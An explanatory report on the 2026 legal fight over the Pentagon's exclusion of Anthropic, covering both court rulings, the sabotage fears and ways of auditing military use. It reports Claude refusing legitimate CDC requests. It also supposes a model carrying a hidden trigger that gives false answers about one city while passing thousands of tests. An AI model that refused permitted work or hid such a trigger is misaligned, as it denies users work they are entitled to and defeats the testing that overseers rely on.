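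Anthropic told the appeals court that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Anthropic had no such access and found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". The Pentagon had also audited its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

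The fear of hidden bias is more reasonable. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the July hearing in California, reports that James Harlow, arguing for the government, said the military can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specifications, but a frontier model is too large and opaque for that. He argued that Anthropic could adopt a new moral position and train it into the next version without telling anyone, so each update would bring a new risk.

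Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were so different from AI, since a supplier could hide self-destruct software in any new shipment. Harlow replied that AI differs even from traditional software because nobody can inspect a model in the same way.

Lin was not persuaded. She wrote in her ruling that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to slip something into an update, and that the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and decides when to install it. The government had produced no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

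Harlow was right that testing has limits. A model could pass 10,000 test prompts and still give false answers whenever a prompt mentioned one city. Testers would catch this only if they happened to ask about that city. But any supplier could deliver such a model, including the ones that replaced Anthropic. OpenAI's cloud safety software may give it more power to interfere during an operation than Anthropic had.

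The "all lawful uses" term would not have protected against sabotage either. Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, told the court that a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage. In March the government said it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the term, but it later said its fear of secret changes applied "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

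Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Contractual limits can make officers unsure what they may do, but they don't give the supplier control of the software.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

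The government's only concrete example of Claude obstructing an official user came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial model refused requests in 2025. Harlow argued that a guardrail had blocked a permitted use, and that the same could happen when the lives of troops or civilians were at risk.

The court record does not describe the prompts. A CDC scientist might, for example, ask which mutations would help a virus spread between people, in order to watch for them, and a model trained not to help anyone make biological weapons might refuse. The refusals could also have come from the commercial version's real-time safeguards, since the court did not say which layer was responsible.

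Anthropic later told the Pentagon by email that the problem was "now almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly.

The episode is poor evidence of a sabotage risk. The staff could see and report Claude's refusal, whereas a saboteur would want the interference to go unnoticed. The episode also involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had built Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals.

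But it does support a narrower worry that training can block legitimate work by accident, and that the customer may need the supplier's help to fix it. A team planning a raid for that night would not be able to wait for a solution as the CDC could. The best precautions are to test the model on the tasks the team will need it for and to keep a second model available.

The same problem would have made it hard for Anthropic to enforce its red lines through training. If Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse any request involving thousands of Americans' names, the model might have refused to help find citizens who needed evacuating from a war zone. A contract can allow evacuation and forbid surveillance, but a model may not be able to tell which of the two a request is for.

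### The appeals court's answer

At the hearing in May, the appeals judges were more interested in how unpredictable and opaque the model was than in whether Anthropic could reach it while it was running. Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget "the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the Pentagon still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might announce new red lines.

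Katsas developed the point in his September opinion, which upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. As Bot Mutiny reports, he wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military could avoid unwelcome training by keeping the version it had already tested, but that version would soon be out of date, and newer ones would come with whatever Anthropic had trained into them. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble", but thought this made no difference under the law at issue.

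His description of the technology is correct, and it doesn't contradict the district court's findings. Anthropic could not interfere with a Claude model already in use, but it could influence the next model.

The danger of that influence depends on how the Pentagon handles new versions. The old model keeps working after Anthropic releases a new one, so the department can test the replacement before switching. If testers find an unwanted refusal, the usual result is a delay. That could still matter in a long war against an enemy whose AI is improving quickly, but it is much less dangerous than losing Claude in the middle of a raid. A bias that the tests missed would be more serious than a delay.

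### Ways to check that the military kept its promise

Anthropic listed several measures the Pentagon could have tried before excluding it, including acceptance criteria for new models, limits on which missions could use Claude, and operational controls for specific uses. These measures would mainly have addressed the Pentagon's fear of interference. Anthropic would not necessarily have learned from them whether the military was respecting the red lines.

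Three other arrangements could do more to show that: an audit by people with security clearances, a complete log held by an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct inside a government department), and a duty for the military to report breaches.

| Arrangement | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared auditors read a sample of prompts and answers | What people asked Claude to do in those cases | Rare breaches, and what people did with the answers |
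| An inspector general holds a log of every prompt and answer | Individual breaches and patterns across many requests | Whether a person checked an answer before acting on it |
| The military must report breaches | Breaches that officials recognise and admit | Anything officials interpret as allowed |

Auditors could include Anthropic's own staff, some of whom already have Top Secret clearances. But a random sample can easily miss rare breaches. If one prompt in 10,000 broke a red line, auditors who read 1,000 random prompts would have only about a 10% chance of finding a breach. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Auditors could search more efficiently by using Claude Gov's risk scores to start with the most suspicious prompts.

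The Pentagon would probably object to Anthropic employees reading prompts from a raid, since it was alarmed when one executive reportedly asked a contractor about the Venezuela operation. Independent auditors would reduce that problem, but they would still need access to some very sensitive material.

A complete log would be better for detecting mass surveillance, because an investigator could see that 5,000 innocent-looking requests together covered a whole city. An investigator could also use it to answer some open questions about the two operations, such as what officials asked Claude during the Venezuela raid on 3 January and whether anyone had used Claude on the school's file before the attack on Minab.

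To check the limit on fully autonomous weapons, the inspector general would also need records from the targeting system showing who approved each strike, when, and what evidence they had seen. A log of Claude's answers alone would not show whether a person made the decision.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that inspectors general belong to the executive branch and the president can remove them. Also sending their findings to the congressional committees that oversee the military would make it harder to hide a breach.

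Reporting duties would require the fewest resources and disclose the least about operations, but they depend most on the honesty and judgement of the people being checked. An official who believes analysing purchased phone records is not "surveillance" would have nothing to report. The duty would work better if it covered specific activities, such as any use of Claude on bulk data about people in the United States, whether or not officials thought it broke the rules.

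The most practical combination would be a log held by the inspector general and a duty to tell Anthropic about any breach without giving operational details. Anthropic would still learn of the breach too late to prevent it, but could then enforce the contract or refuse to supply another version.

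## The court rulings and the end of Pentagon use

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws at once, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. In August 2026, a judge in California struck down one exclusion. Four weeks later, appeals judges in Washington upheld the other, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems.

### Two laws with different definitions of risk

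Congress passed the older law, known as Section 3252, as part of the defense bill for 2011. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks using malware on a USB drive. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and commanding troops.

The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of government agencies. Congress evidently borrowed much of the older law's definition, but the changes it made to the wording turned out to be important.

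| | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What this might do to the system or product | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" it | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" it |
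| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Suppose a company openly trains its model to refuse to design missiles because it thinks the model would design them badly. It would be odd to call the company an adversary subverting a military system. But the company is a "person", and if "manipulate" just means controlling how something works, the company is manipulating the model's function, even though its intentions are good.

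### Michael's memorandum

Both exclusions rest largely on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March. He described a risk that had grown in four steps:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It asked for a role in approving operational decisions.
3. It used the negotiations for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
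4. Its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

In a brief legal argument, Michael wrote that Anthropic was using restrictive contract terms to "grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the definition in Section 3252. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or hide changes in it.

Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February. Michael's memorandum supporting the decision is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote this assessment. He told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but did not say that the Pentagon had changed the regulation.

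### The California injunction and judgment

In her first ruling, on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation until the court decides the case. She blocked Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

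In her judgment of 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" term without speaking publicly.

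Lin rejected this because of the timing and the officials' own words. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

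Michael's memorandum is better evidence of retaliation than the timing, because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as one of the reasons for the designation. Hegseth had already set 27 February as the deadline for accepting the term, so a punishment for the refusal alone would have come on the same day.

Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

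Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to hear the case against it and reply before the government takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought that with an earlier chance to reply, the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to deployed models.

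Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and it was unusual only in asking questions and explaining its refusal in public. If stubborn bargaining could turn a supplier into a potential adversary, the law would hardly limit the secretary. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. His identical letters to six committees did not discuss any.

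The broadest part of Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal power to order this and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin struck it down anyway because Hegseth had never withdrawn it and contractors had taken it seriously.

She also doubted that officials expected sabotage. In April Anthropic had announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it. A government could reasonably trust a model to look for software flaws but not to help plan a raid. But if it feared that Anthropic might sabotage its models, it would be reckless to bring a new one into its cyber defences.

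Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also ruled in favor of some agencies that had not acted on the order or had taken only interim steps.

### The appeals court upholds the exclusion

Anthropic filed its case under the 2018 law directly with the D.C. Circuit on 9 March, the same day it sued in California. It asked the judges to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case.

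On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges accepted that the company would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and called the legal questions "novel and difficult". But they thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The refusal did not decide who was right, but left the exclusion in force while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic's other business.

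Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the judges in May that Hegseth had jumped to a "never-before-used blacklisting authority", Courthouse News reported. Dunbar argued that if Hegseth did not trust the Pentagon's tests to find hidden restrictions in future versions of Claude, he could deal with that when deciding how to buy them. Judge Gregory Katsas called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" but was concerned about its restrictions.

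On 25 September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. In outline, the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, as well as putting them in contracts.
2. Restrictions of this kind had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
3. A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred a use of Claude in an ongoing military operation.
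4. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would work as it needed.
5. This uncertainty was a national security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers, even if Anthropic meant no harm.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to a Reuters story in Defense News.

The majority's argument is weakest where it infers Claude's behavior from the contract. A contract term cannot make Claude refuse a request, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to enforce its two red lines. The majority's worry makes more sense for future versions, because a company willing to lose a government customer over these red lines might also train its next model to enforce them.

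The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The free speech ruling depends on the Pentagon having acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. That is hard to reconcile with the government's position in California, where its lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. If that was the Pentagon's concern, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting the term.

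### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision an overreach and said she saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously, according to Bloomberg Government. President Trump appointed the other two judges and President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the panel did not split along party lines.

Her point about malice is central to the case. The statute's text gives the majority's reading some support, since Congress chose "any person" over "adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert". A well-meaning supplier can also cause a military operation to fail, and its motives would not change the danger to soldiers.

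But lawyers often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. In the 2018 law, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which suggests it means some other kind of hostile interference. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress had other threats in mind.

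The broad reading of "manipulate" would also let the secretary treat almost any unwanted safety feature as a supply chain risk, because every manufacturer controls the design and operation of its own product. An email program that blocks dangerous attachments can deny a user a file she needs, but few people would call its developer a security threat for that reason. The secretary would still have to find the exclusion necessary for national security, but courts tend to defer to the government on that question.

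CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is fair because a supplier can't easily predict which of its safeguards a future secretary will dislike.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk because they used different definitions. Lin had to find a potential adversary and could not, while Katsas needed to find only a person whose control over the product created a risk.

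They don't explain the disagreement about the Constitution, which is the same in both cases. The courts disagreed about it partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to judge Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which both look much more like punishment than a decision to keep Claude off military networks does. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law.

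But Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth made it on the same day as the designation Katsas upheld, and both designations relied on Michael's memorandum. The two courts therefore reached conflicting conclusions about why the Pentagon acted.

They also differ on when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Lin relied partly on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit itself, in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The judges in that case required notice before such a label takes effect, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency. Katsas accepted notice that reached Anthropic by email on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination. The Pentagon had a plausible reason to stop new purchases quickly, but the need for secrecy or speed is harder to see because Hegseth had already announced the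 decision publicly and planned to keep using Claude for six more months.

### Who can still use Claude

After both rulings, the rules depend on whose work Claude is doing.

| Who wants to use Claude | Position after September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon staff | Excluded under the 2018 law |
| A contractor working for the Pentagon | Excluded for that work |
| The same contractor on unrelated work | Allowed, because Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban |
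| A civilian agency | Allowed, though it may choose another supplier |

A company that makes radars for both the Navy and civilian airports could use Claude to write software for the airport radars but not the Navy radars.

Anthropic estimated that the government's actions together would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns after the February orders. Lin's judgment removes much of that threat, but Anthropic still cannot sell Claude for Pentagon work, directly or through a company such as Palantir.

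The Pentagon wanted a formal exclusion partly because Claude had reached the military mostly inside Palantir's software. The Pentagon could decline to renew its own contract with Anthropic, as any customer can, but the government told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum, and that existing rules appeared to cover risky subcontractors.

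### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether the Venezuela raid or the Iran strikes broke Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic was suing over its exclusion, not a breach of contract. Katsas mentioned the dispute about a military operation as a source of uncertainty for the Pentagon, and he did not need to decide whose reading of the contract was correct.

The courts did not decide whether Anthropic's two red lines are wise. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, so a victory for Anthropic would not require the department to accept limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that AI in warfare has an obvious "potential for misuse", but the majority left the defense secretary to balance the risks.

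Thayer filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon. In his response to Lin's judgment, he agreed with Anthropic that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier staying in a critical military system while keeping control over some lawful uses.

### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days. The order also required officials to put the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, citing the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

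That deadline was the beginning of September. The Pentagon missed it for at least a tenth of the work, according to Michael's figures, but Palantir said the department had replaced Claude by October.

The lawsuits did not stop the Pentagon from changing suppliers. Lin had left it free to do so, and the exclusion under the 2018 law was in force throughout. For the military, the remaining litigation is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic can compete for future work.

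### The dispute in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

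By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split decision and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Even if the court reheard the case, Claude's exclusion would stay in force unless the judges suspended or overturned it.

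In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. It did not seek an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal concerns the temporary injunction, so overturning the August judgment would require a separate appeal. It is unclear whether the government has filed one.

Anthropic and the government remained in contact despite their dispute. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and Anthropic described the discussions as "productive and constructive". They covered possible work with Mythos but did not settle the disagreement over surveillance and weapons.

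Unlike the courts, Congress could settle that argument by setting limits that apply to every supplier's model. It does not appear to have written either red line into law. Even the Senate committee's draft defence bill would let the Pentagon field a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its review.
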